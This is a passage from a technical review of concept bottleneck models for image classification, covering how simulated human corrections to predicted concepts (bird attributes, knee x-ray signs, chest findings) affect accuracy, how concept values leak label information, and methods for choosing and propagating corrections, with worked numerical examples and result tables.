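Joint training can widen the gap further, because it may change what g's concept values represent if that improves f's predictions. The size of this effect depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss. Koh and colleagues normally used λ = 1 for knees. When they lowered it to 0.01, giving the ten concept losses a combined weight of 0.1, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. If g's bone spur value has come to represent general severity, f will use it that way, and replacing it with the true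 spur score can make f's prediction worse.

The same thing can happen even when f is not at fault. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a "curved beak" value that actually depends on cues to the species elsewhere in the picture. A person who corrects the value after looking at the beak supplies a fact about the beak, but f has learned to use that value as evidence about the whole bird. Almudévar and colleagues also found that the error of standard models could rise as the program corrected more concepts, which they attribute to leakage. On animal images, where they measured little leakage in any model, all the models responded to correction in nearly the same way.

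Passing probabilities to f narrows the gap for birds. The recorded values are 0 and 1, and a probability can equal or come very close to either, so the program can copy them in directly. Koh and colleagues trained a joint bird model this way with the same λ, and this time corrections reduced its error. However, its error before correction was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often someone will correct the model.

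*CBM-Bench* (2026) later found a similar trade-off. Models that pass graded values to f tended to be more accurate than models that pass only zeros and ones, but also to have a higher "intervention risk", which adds a leakage score to two penalties for detecting concepts unfaithfully. This score is a rule of thumb that weights its three parts equally, and it predicts how reliable corrections will be without measuring their effect.

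One of the knee results doesn't fit this explanation. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network they used as f with a single weighted sum, accuracy before correction was about the same, but corrections helped less. This happened even with independent training, where f learns from true values, the same kind of input that corrections supply. They called the result surprising and could not explain it.

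The grade may depend on combinations of signs, such as a narrow joint space together with bone spurs, which a weighted sum can't represent. Before correction, errors in the predicted concepts might hide this weakness. Once the concepts are right, the remaining error comes from f.

### Corrections that reveal the species

The recorded bird values are class-level labels, because majority voting gave every photograph of a species the same values. Koh and colleagues warned that this makes their bird results optimistic. Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with what workers had recorded for each photograph and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only the answers workers were surest of raised the figure to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

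The female red-winged blackbird from the section on labelling is brown and streaked, but most photographs of her species show black males. If the model correctly predicts a brown back, the program "corrects" this by marking the brown back as absent and a black back as present. The new values describe the picture less accurately, but they match what f has learned about red-winged blackbirds, so f is more likely to predict the right label. The simulation counts this as a successful correction, though a person looking at the photograph would never make it.

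*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that each species in this version of the data has its own profile of concept values, which fully determines the label. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* keeps these profiles so that the concept list is complete. Every correction therefore helps identify the species, and a few corrections can reveal a lot about it. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 256 possibilities, and the dataset has only 200 species.

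Shin and colleagues tested the effect by training and correcting models with the workers' original labels for each photograph. Random corrections no longer reduced the species error. When they corrected the worst predictions first, which requires knowing the true values, the error fell less than it had with class-level labels and began to rise again after about ten corrections.

Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero when the labels were class-level. A similar result is unlikely with the original labels, because the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on them identified only 37.5% of the birds.

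The original labels are noisy, so this comparison probably understates what a careful observer could achieve, while class-level labels overstate it. The true benefit of correcting these models is somewhere in between, but neither set of labels is good enough to measure it precisely.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows how misleading labels tied to the class can be. A bird model with random words as its concepts was as accurate as an unrestricted classifier when machines assigned each concept only to pictures of particular classes. Simulated correction of these concepts would presumably work well too, although nobody could look at a bird and judge whether a random word applied to it.

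Some researchers make the test harder by leaving concepts out. CUB-Incomplete, used in both *In Defense of Information Leakage* and *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, keeps a random seven of the 28 concept groups, with 22 concepts in total, so the remaining values may no longer determine the species. The labels are still class-level, so a brown female can still be labelled as having a black back.

Majority voting is also unfair to unusual members of a class. Shin and colleagues describe the black tern, which has black underparts in most photographs and white ones in a few. A model may have to predict black underparts for a white-bellied tern to get the species right, and correcting the colour to white can make the species prediction wrong. They imagine the same problem in a model that predicts people's occupations, with race as one of its concepts. If most of the physicians in the training data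 were white, the model might recognise an Asian person as a physician only if it predicts the wrong race.

### Parts that are out of sight

Class-level labels include features that a photograph doesn't show, and Koh and colleagues tried to keep the program from using those features. Their main text describes replacing a value only if the relevant part of the bird is visible, but in their appendix, the program sets the concepts for hidden parts to 0 regardless of the class-level label.

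Setting hidden features to 0 can mislead the label predictor, because 0 also means that a feature is absent. If a black tern's wings are hidden, the program marks them as not black. The label predictor learned from training data in which every black tern had black wings, so it receives evidence against the right species.

Shin and colleagues measured the damage on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But the species error kept rising as the program made more corrections, and ended at more than seven times its starting value. They recommend not applying the rule to hidden parts. The obvious alternative would be to leave the prediction unchanged, which is also closer to what a person would do if asked about a wing they can't see.

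The bird test has two flaws: class-level labels make corrections look more helpful than they would be, while zeros for hidden parts make them look less helpful. The published curves combine both effects, so they are better evidence of how models compare under the same rules than of how much a birdwatcher could improve any of them.

### Treating every recorded value as correct

The program enters every correction as certain and adds no mistakes of its own, and f uses whatever value it receives. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected answers about the birds in which people could grade how sure they were. Colours and sizes were especially ambiguous. Using uncertain values for the corrections had a large effect on the results, but training the model with them seemed to help little.

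Graded answers can also be hard to interpret. People favoured 0, 100 and the slider's default setting of 50, so an answer of 50 might mean that someone was unsure or that they hadn't moved the slider.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested models with deliberately wrong concept values as well as right ones. Models whose internal features matched the named concepts more closely were helped more by the right values and harmed more by the wrong ones. A model whose error falls steeply under perfect correction could therefore also get much worse when a careless user enters wrong values.

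### Where true values are not enough

Corrections can repair only the errors that come from wrong concept values. Shin and colleagues repeated their tests on SkinCon, where dermatologists labelled each photograph separately. The models used 22 concepts to classify skin conditions as benign or malignant. Correcting every concept left the error, averaged over the two classes, at around 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. With sequential and joint training, corrections increased the error. Shin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 5 for joint training, but none solved the problem. They suspect that the concept list is too limited and that the models had relied on leakage, which the corrections removed.

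They then generated artificial data to separate the possible causes. When they added noise to the inputs, g made more mistakes, but corrections could still fix them. Halving the error took two corrections with moderate noise and 17 with extreme noise.

Hiding concepts had a more lasting effect. When half of them were missing from the list, the error was still about 13% after the program had corrected all the others, compared with zero when the list was complete. Letting examples of the same class differ in their concept values also raised the error, both before and after correction. Majority voting removes this kind of variation from the bird data, which helps explain why simulated corrections work much better there than on photographs of skin.

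## Which concept to correct and how far a correction carries

People have time to check only a few concepts, so researchers have looked for ways to get more out of each correction. A program can choose which concept a person should check, use the person's answer to update related concepts, or reuse that answer on later pictures.

Researchers measured nearly all of the gains described here with simulated corrections. They did not test whether people can answer the questions a program picks, how long the answers take, or how people react when concept values they did not correct also change.

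### Choosing which concept to ask about

The simplest rule is to ask about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In one of Park's comparisons, five corrections chosen this way brought a bird model to 87.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for five random ones. But a concept can be uncertain and still make no difference to the label. For example, asking about eye colour helps little if every plausible species has black eyes.

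Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept a score that also takes account of its effect on the label and the cost of asking:

score = α × uncertainty + β × importance − γ × cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability p,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. To find the importance, the program takes the label that the model currently predicts and computes its probability twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent. It averages the two results, weighting them by p and 1 − p. The importance is the difference between this average and the label's current probability, ignoring the sign.

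The program rescales uncertainty and importance to between 0 and 1, and developers tune the weights α, β and γ on held-out images. The program requests a value for the concept with the highest score, enters the answer and recomputes the scores. It repeats this until it has used up its budget.

The blackbird model from the start of the report gave the red wing patch a value of 0.2 and the yellow head 0.4, and wrongly predicted a yellow-headed blackbird with a probability of 0.622.

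| | Red wing patch | Yellow head |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Probability of yellow-headed if present | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Probability of yellow-headed if absent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | 0.626 | 0.529 |
| Importance (difference from 0.622) | 0.004 | 0.093 |

Suppose the largest importance on the held-out pictures was 0.2, so the rescaled values are 0.02 and 0.47. If all three weights are 1 and both questions cost nothing, the head scores 1.44 and the patch 0.74. The program therefore asks about the head. The birdwatcher answers that the head isn't yellow, and the probability of a red-winged blackbird rises to 0.75. If the head question cost 0.9 and the patch question 0.1, the scores would be 0.54 and 0.64, and the program would ask about the patch.

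The importance of the red patch is almost zero even though the answer could reverse the prediction. A "yes" would cut the probability of yellow-headed from 0.62 to 0.13, but a "no" is four times as likely and would raise it slightly, so the two effects cancel out in the average. Averaging the changes without their signs would have given 0.20 for the patch and 0.35 for the head. The uncertainty term partly makes up for this weakness, and on birds Chauhan and colleagues found that the two terms together worked better than either alone.

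Their rule did better than the fixed order of questions that worked best on held-out pictures. This was true for birds, knees and CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays from Stanford Hospital. The paper gives two figures for the gain from five questions: 5–10% over competing methods in the abstract, and 20–25% over any fixed order in the results. A program that chose its questions by looking at the correct label, which no real system could do, did noticeably better still.

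Corrections have an unusually large effect in the chest x-ray task because the model has to decide whether an x-ray shows any abnormality, and most of the 13 concepts are particular abnormalities, such as a fracture. Someone who marks a fracture as present has practically told the model that the x-ray is abnormal.

Chauhan and colleagues set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for the chest concepts after consulting experts, because almost anyone can spot some findings but only a radiologist can spot others. For birds and knees they drew the costs at random. Branson and colleagues had a firmer basis for their twenty-questions program because they measured how long people took to answer and how often they gave each answer.

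The choice of questions also depends on a respondent who can answer all of them correctly. In one example, the questions in the fixed order are about the bill and the wing colour, which are easy to see in the photograph. The questions selected by the rule of Chauhan and colleagues are about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are folded. The model is uncertain about these features because the picture barely shows them, and a person would have trouble seeing them too. A simulated correction can still supply an answer, because the class-level label describes the species.

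### Learning to request corrections

Chauhan and colleagues add their rule to a finished model that was not trained to use corrections. *Learning to Receive Help* introduces IntCEM, an extension of the concept embedding model that includes corrections in its training.

For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers from the image, e⁺ for the concept being present and e⁻ for it being absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes a mixture to the label predictor f:

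e = p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻.

Suppose the lists for "red wing patch" have only two numbers each, with e⁺ = (2, 1) and e⁻ = (0, −1), and p is 0.2. Then f receives (0.4, −0.6). If a person corrects the concept to "present", p becomes 1 and f receives (2, 1). The bird models in these experiments used 16 numbers per concept.

The person chooses between the two lists but can't read or edit the numbers in them. The model computes both lists from the image, so they can carry other information about the bird, which makes leakage a particular concern with this design.

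IntCEM adds a third part to the model, a small network that chooses which concept to request next. During training, the program first corrects each concept with a probability of 25%. The new network then chooses up to six more, one at a time, and the program fills in their recorded values.

The network learns by imitation. At each step, the program uses the correct species to find the correction that would raise that species' probability the most. The network doesn't receive the correct species, but training penalises it for choosing a different concept. In use, it has to choose using the concept embeddings and the list of concepts already corrected.

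Training also penalises wrong labels before and after the T requested corrections, with more weight on the second:

label loss = (loss before + γᵀ × loss after) / (1 + γᵀ).

With the usual γ of 1.1 and six corrections, γᵀ is about 1.77, so the loss after correction has 64% of the total weight. The whole model therefore learns both to request corrections and to use them well.

On birds, the versions of IntCEM that put less weight on the imitation penalty were about 78% accurate without corrections, one point below the ordinary concept embedding model. After enough corrections in random order, IntCEM was more accurate than the ordinary model given corrections chosen by a program that knew the right species. IntCEM's own requests for corrections worked at least as well as those chosen by the rule of Chauhan and colleagues, and were up to about twice as fast to compute. A request network trained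 after the rest of the model did worse, as did a version of IntCEM trained on random corrections.

Concept predictions were worse with a high weight on the imitation penalty than with a low one. The chance that the model scored a random bird with a feature above a random bird without it was 93.4% with the low weight and 89.6% with the high one. IntCEM also showed more leakage than either concept embedding models or basic concept bottleneck models. Developers who want people to read the concepts as well as correct them may therefore not want the version that improves fastest under correction.

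### Updating related concepts with a Gaussian

When a person tells a basic model that a bird's wing is black, the model's estimate of the back's colour stays the same, although birds with black wings often have black backs. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* lets that estimate change too. For each picture, the concept predictor returns a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, defined by an average for each logit and a covariance matrix, which records how much each logit varies and which ones rise and fall together.

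After a correction, the standard formula for a Gaussian gives the new average for a related concept:

new back logit = old back logit + (covariance of back and wing / variance of wing) × (change in wing logit).

Since "present" has no natural finite logit, the model sets the logit to the value that best supports the person's answer within a 99% confidence region around its own estimate. For a single concept, this always moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations.

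Suppose the logits for "black wing" and "black back" are both −0.4, a probability of 40%. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When a person marks the wing as black, its logit rises by 2.58, so the logit for the back rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06 to 1.66, a probability of 84%. The label predictor then receives a 1 for the wing and, for the other concepts, zeros and ones drawn at random from the updated probabilities.

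The size of the step doesn't depend on how surprising the person's answer is. If the model had already given the black wing a 95% probability and the person confirmed it, the back's logit would still rise by 2.06, unless the model had also learned smaller variances or a weaker correlation for that picture.

The covariance matrix can be the same for every picture or different for each. Separate matrices worked better on bird pictures, but they make the model much larger, because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of concepts. Hoffmann and colleagues found a way to add this kind of covariance to an existing concept bottleneck model without retraining it from scratch.

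### Updating related concepts with latent classes

Park replaces the Gaussian with a set of latent classes, each a typical combination of concepts. One might stand for all-black birds and another for brown birds with streaks. The model learns these classes from the concept labels, without the species labels. For each picture, it estimates the probability of every latent class and, within each class, the probability of every concept.

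Suppose a model has two latent classes, "mostly black" and "mostly brown", and assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for a photograph. Suppose also that the concept probabilities are as follows.

| Latent class | Black wing | Black back | Black belly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly black | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Mostly brown | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The predicted probability of a black wing is the average over the two classes, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.32 for a black back and 0.31 for a black belly.

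A person now marks the wing as black. By Bayes' rule, the program multiplies the probability of each latent class by the probability of that answer within the class. This gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "mostly black" and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "mostly brown". Dividing both by their total, 0.34, gives new probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21. The probability of a black back becomes 0.79 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.05, or about 0.76.

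| | Probability of "mostly black" | Black wing | Black back | Black belly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Wing marked as black | 0.79 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Back then marked as not black | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |

The second answer undoes most of what the model inferred from the first, because few birds in the "mostly black" class lack a black back. The update is exact under the model's assumptions, so it doesn't need an invented logit. Its size also depends on how surprising the answer is. If the model had started with a probability of 0.95 for "mostly black", confirming the black wing would have raised the probability of a black back only from 0.91 to 0.94.

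Park compared the two methods on CUB, correcting the most uncertain remaining concept at each step. In this comparison, the basic model passed only zeros and ones to the label predictor.

| Model | No corrections | Five corrections | Average over all numbers of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Stochastic | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Latent class | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

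Five corrections therefore added almost 25 percentage points with latent classes, but fewer than 10 in the basic model. The averages are much closer because every model does well once most of the 112 concepts are correct. Park also added latent classes to a concept embedding model, and its average rose from 87.5% to 99.3%.

The bird data suit this method unusually well because, with class-level labels, they contain at most 200 different combinations of concept values. Park's bird model had 200 latent classes, enough for one per species, but some classes covered several similar species, such as a group of black birds that included Brewer's blackbird and the American crow.

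Park also measured how closely the model learned these combinations. On a typical test picture, it gave the exact recorded list of all 112 values a probability of about 30%, compared with less than one in ten million for the basic model. A few answers are then enough for it to identify the right row of the species table and fill in the other values.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which had no such table. These are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, with concept labels that CLIP assigned to each picture. The average accuracy over all corrections on CIFAR-10 was 84.5% with latent classes and 83.0% with the stochastic model. On CIFAR-100, it was 51.0% with latent classes and 48.5% with the stochastic model. The stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections on both collections, which Park attributes to the model's large steps.

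Passing corrections on to related concepts could also spread the errors in class-level labels. If a person correctly marks a female red-winged blackbird's back as brown, a model trained on those labels will shift towards species with brown backs and change its other estimates to match. The basic model would change only the back-colour value. Simulated corrections can't reveal this problem, because they use the same class-level labels.

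Latent classes can allow for mistaken answers, as Branson and colleagues did in their bird program. If people are wrong 20% of the time, the chance that someone reports a black wing on a "mostly black" bird falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a "mostly brown" bird, it rises from 0.1 to 0.26. The answer then raises the probability of a black back only to 0.54 instead of 0.76. When Park flipped 20% of the simulated answers at random, this adjustment raised average bird accuracy from 82.3% to 93.7%. However, the program had to be given the error rate in advance, and real mistakes are rarely random.

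### Reusing corrections on similar pictures

An ordinary correction affects only one picture, so a person may have to fix the same mistake repeatedly. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory to the model. It stores each correction with the corrected picture's encoding, the list of numbers that the concept predictor computes just before its final layer.

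When a new picture arrives, the program finds the stored encoding closest to it. If the distance is below a threshold, the program applies the correction stored with that encoding. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. Developers set the threshold as high as they can without making the model less accurate than it would be with no stored corrections.

The memory raised accuracy on birds from 64.8% to 69.1%. Among the pictures to which the program applied a stored correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Together, these figures imply that the program applied stored corrections to only about one picture in 20.

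The test was also easy. Steinmann and colleagues stored simulated corrections for the original test photographs, then tested the model on copies of those photographs with changed colours, blur or added noise. The result shows that a correction can carry over to another version of the same picture, but not that it would help with a different bird of the same species. Retraining the model on the corrected pictures worked better, at 74.7%.

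In a test on handwritten digits with very few nines in the training data, the memory raised accuracy from 91.2% to 94.0%, while retraining raised it to 91.8%. In a third test, where the digit could be identified from colours in the training pictures, retraining reached 88.1% and the memory only 74.9%.

A memory still has practical advantages. Adding a correction requires no training, and developers can look through the stored corrections and delete any mistaken ones, which the program would otherwise apply to every similar picture.

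The program can also use stored mistakes to choose which pictures a person should check. Steinmann and colleagues compared this with flagging pictures whose top label had a low probability. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random wrong prediction as more suspicious than a random right one. On ordinary bird pictures, using stored mistakes scored 84.8% and using low probability scored 83.7%. When every training picture had a coloured patch that gave away the species and the test pictures had none, the scores were 85.1% and 77.4%.

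### Removing a concept for every picture

Sometimes the concept value is right but the label predictor shouldn't be using it. If a model recognises beds partly by the cats on them, changing the "cat" value for one picture won't help with the next. A developer can instead remove the concept's contribution to the label for all pictures.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed this kind of edit for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a concept layer and a new label predictor to an already trained network. Bénard and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with two label predictors, the usual weighted sum and their own Hoeffding model. The Hoeffding model replaces each weight with a curve, so a concept can have little effect until its value passes a threshold. It also tends to leave out concepts that only duplicate information from others.

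In one test, most of the beds in the training pictures had cats on them, while those in the test pictures had dogs. Bénard and colleagues set the contribution of the irrelevant concepts to zero without retraining. Accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero with the weighted sum and from 87% to 82% with the Hoeffding model. Over six tests of this kind, overall accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1% with the weighted sum and from 84.8% to 83.1% with the Hoeffding model.

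The two-concept blackbird model shows how removing a concept can ruin a label predictor. Its score is 3 × (red wing patch) − 4 × (yellow head) + 0.5. Without the yellow-head term, the score is never below 0.5, so the model labels every bird a red-winged blackbird. The other weight and the constant worked only in combination with the removed concept.

Retraining the label predictor on the remaining concepts avoids this. Bénard and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird cut-outs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, the background nearly always matches the kind of bird. Removing the background concepts lowered the Hoeffding model's overall accuracy from 70.4% to 61.4%, but retraining with only the bird concepts raised it to 72.7%. The weighted sum's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, then rose to 71.6% with retraining.

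Even after retraining, the Hoeffding model recognised only 41.3% of waterbirds on land. The concept scores came from CLIP, so the score for "duck-like body" may still depend on the background after "lake" is removed from the list.

Unlike the simulated corrections, these edits reflect Bénard and colleagues' own decisions about which concepts were irrelevant. But the researchers knew how the datasets had been altered, which a developer with an ordinary dataset would not.

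### Making standard networks correctable

Koh and colleagues had noted that a probe can recover a concept from a standard network without showing how to change it. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a way. They first train a probe to predict the concepts from the network's internal activity z at one layer. To make a correction, the program searches for new activity z′ that gives the desired concept values c′ while staying close to the original. It minimises

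λ × (error of the probe's prediction from z′, compared with c′) + (distance between z and z′),

where a larger λ gives more weight to matching the correction. The rest of the network then computes a new label from z′.

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, z = (1, 2), and the probe's logit for "black wing" is 2z₁ − z₂. The logit is 0, so the probability is 50%. The smallest change to z that raises the logit to 3, and so the probability to 95%, gives z′ = (2.2, 1.4).

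Whether this affects the label depends on how the rest of the network uses the two numbers. If the score for "crow" is z₁ + 2z₂, it stays at 5 after the change. The probe detects the black wing, and the edit changes its output, but the network doesn't use the probe's combination of the two numbers to recognise crows.

Laguna and colleagues address this by retraining the part of the network that follows the edited layer to minimise the label loss after simulated corrections. The retraining needs concept labels only for a small validation set, and in the version they tested it leaves the earlier layers and the probe unchanged. They measure how correctable a network is by the average fall in its label loss over many pictures and corrections.

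On photographs of animals, corrections improved even the standard network, which did better than a concept bottleneck model after retraining. In an artificial task where the concepts contained everything needed for the label, corrections helped the concept bottleneck model much more than the standard network until Laguna and colleagues retrained the standard network. When they left out some concepts, the standard network did better than the concept bottleneck model, and retraining made corrections to the standard network more effective.

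The results on chest x-rays from a Boston hospital were less encouraging for standard networks. Corrections did not help until the network was retrained, but then they improved it more than they improved the concept bottleneck model. Retraining also helped slightly before any correction. The chance that the network scored a random x-ray from one class above a random one from the other rose from 78.9% to 80.8%. The concept bottleneck model's figure was 76.5%.

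The model had to decide whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were mostly specific findings, as in the experiments of Chauhan and colleagues. Marking one as present should therefore nearly determine the label. The standard network did not respond to such corrections, which suggests that it made little use of the activity the probe had learned to read those findings from.

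## Whether predicted concepts mean what their names say

Someone who reads "black wing: 0.9" next to a photograph will take it as a statement about the bird's wing. The usual check on such values is concept accuracy, the share of predicted concepts that match the recorded labels. When it is high, the values will usually match the labels on new photographs that resemble the training ones. But the model may still have inferred the wing colour from the head, and the value may contain information about the species that is unrelated to wings.

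Concept accuracy also varies little between models whose species accuracy differs widely. Galliamov and colleagues trained 21 versions of their bird models. Concept accuracy stayed between 95.0% and 96.2%, while species accuracy ranged from 63.9% to 77.8%. Even at 96% concept accuracy, a model gets four or five of the 112 concepts wrong in a typical photograph.

Researchers have developed tests for leakage, which is information about the label that a concept value carries beyond the attribute it is named for. Other tests check which part of the image the value depends on.

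### One concept and three species

Suppose a model has only one concept, "black wing", and has to tell apart grackles, blackbirds and crows. All three have black wings and are equally common in the pictures, so the true value of the concept is no help, and guessing would be right a third of the time. But suppose the concept predictor returns 0.6 for grackles, 0.8 for blackbirds and 0.95 for crows. All these values round to "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor then computes three scores and picks the largest:

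grackle = 0

blackbird = 10 × (black wing) − 7

crow = 30 × (black wing) − 24.5

| Photograph | Black wing | Grackle | Blackbird | Crow | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grackle | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | −6.5 | Grackle |
| Blackbird | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Blackbird |
| Crow | 0.95 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | Crow |
| Any of them, after rounding | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 | Crow |

The model identifies every bird correctly, but it relies on a code in the exact concept values that someone reading "black wing: 0.8" would not recognise. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes the code, and accuracy falls to one third. Confirming that a wing is black has the same effect, because it also sets the value to 1. A person who correctly confirms that a grackle's wing is black therefore causes the model to mislabel the bird.

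### Leakage from irrelevant concepts

Joint training can produce such a code directly, because it rewards the concept predictor for helping to predict the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage also occurs without joint training. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the pictures, so the true value of both concepts was always "no".

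In one experiment, the concept predictor was trained first, without the odd and even labels, and a label predictor was then trained on its outputs. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The concept predictor's score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Different digits lie at different distances, so the scores preserve some of the differences between them. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the pictures varied most, and that direction alone separated odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

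Even meaningless concepts can carry this information. Mahinpei and colleagues made random concepts by dividing the space of possible images in two with a random flat surface and labelling every image on one side "true". They then tried to use these concepts to tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from predicted scores |
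|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. With 100 random concepts, most of the information needed for classification passed through the bottleneck. Yes-or-no concept values carried less information but still allowed 78.3% accuracy, so rounding is only a partial remedy. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant concepts can leak information even when their values are limited to zeros and ones.

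Leakage is stronger when the concept list leaves out something the label depends on. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. Those two determine the label when they agree, but they disagree half the time and then allow only a guess, so the best accuracy achievable from them is 75%. A jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Its two concept values had taken on information about the third concept, and either one could rank an example with that concept above one without it about 75% of the time.

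Adding a spare, unlabelled unit to the bottleneck did not solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn the missing concept. Training the concept values to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other.

### Grading a knee from one sign

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues ran a similar test on real knee x-rays. They trained models with just one of the ten concepts at a time. For comparison, they also predicted the severity grade from the radiologist's recorded score for that concept alone. The table gives the error in the predicted grade.

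| Source of the concept value | One concept (best to worst) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologist's score | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model graded knees almost as well with any single concept as with all ten, and better than is possible from the radiologist's score for any single sign. Its predicted value for a bone spur, for example, must therefore have carried information about the overall severity of the disease. With one concept, the sequential and independent models performed much closer to the level that a single sign allows. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that achieves the design's aims.

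### Measuring leakage in bits

The most common formal definition of leakage uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A).

H(B) is the uncertainty about B in bits, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows A. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the value the model passes on, and Y for the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines two forms of leakage:

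task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

With three equally common species, the uncertainty about the label is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The true value of "black wing" is the same for all three, so it supplies 0 bits. The scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 identify the species exactly, so they supply all 1.58 bits, and all of that information is leakage. Inter-concept leakage would occur if the "black wing" score also predicted the bird's eye colour better than the true wing colour does.

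In real data, the scores of different species overlap, and researchers have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of pictures. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) is one of several attempts. Estimation is hardest for designs that pass on many numbers per concept.

A simpler warning sign, suggested by Mahinpei and colleagues, is that the label is easier to predict from graded concept values than from yes-or-no ones. The gap varies between experiments, even on the same birds. Park found that the basic model was 67.5% accurate with graded values and 67.3% with yes-or-no values, while Galliamov and colleagues found accuracies of 70.8% and 65.0% for jointly trained models. The gap is also an imperfect measure, because rounding concept values to yes or no removes legitimate information as well as any code for the label. For example, a value of 0.55 can indicate that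 the wing is hard to see.

### Yes-or-no concepts that depend on each other

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, aimed to prevent leakage by using yes-or-no concept values, without losing accuracy. They trained the label predictor of these "hard" models on the recorded concepts, so it could not learn to use extra information encoded in the predicted ones. They attributed the lower accuracy of hard models to incomplete concept lists and to predicting each concept separately.

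Separate predictions are a problem because they can combine concepts in ways that never occur in the data. Suppose every bird in the data has a crown and throat of the same colour, and in one dark photograph the model gives each a 50% chance of being black. A hard model draws zeros and ones according to these probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions. If it draws the two concepts separately, half of its draws combine a black crown with a pale throat or the reverse.

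Their solution is to predict the concepts in sequence, with each prediction taking account of the values already drawn:

p(c₁, c₂, …, c₁₁₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c₁₁₂ | x, c₁, …, c₁₁₁).

If the model samples a black crown, the chance of a black throat becomes 100%, so the impossible combinations no longer occur. When a person corrects a concept late in the sequence, the program samples many complete lists of concepts containing that correction and gives more weight to those in which the correction was likely, so the correction also changes the estimates for earlier concepts.

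The table shows their results for birds. The first column of figures counts only photographs for which the model predicted all 112 concepts correctly, so it is a much stricter measure than ordinary concept accuracy.

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Graded values, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Graded values, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Graded values, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
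| Hard, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

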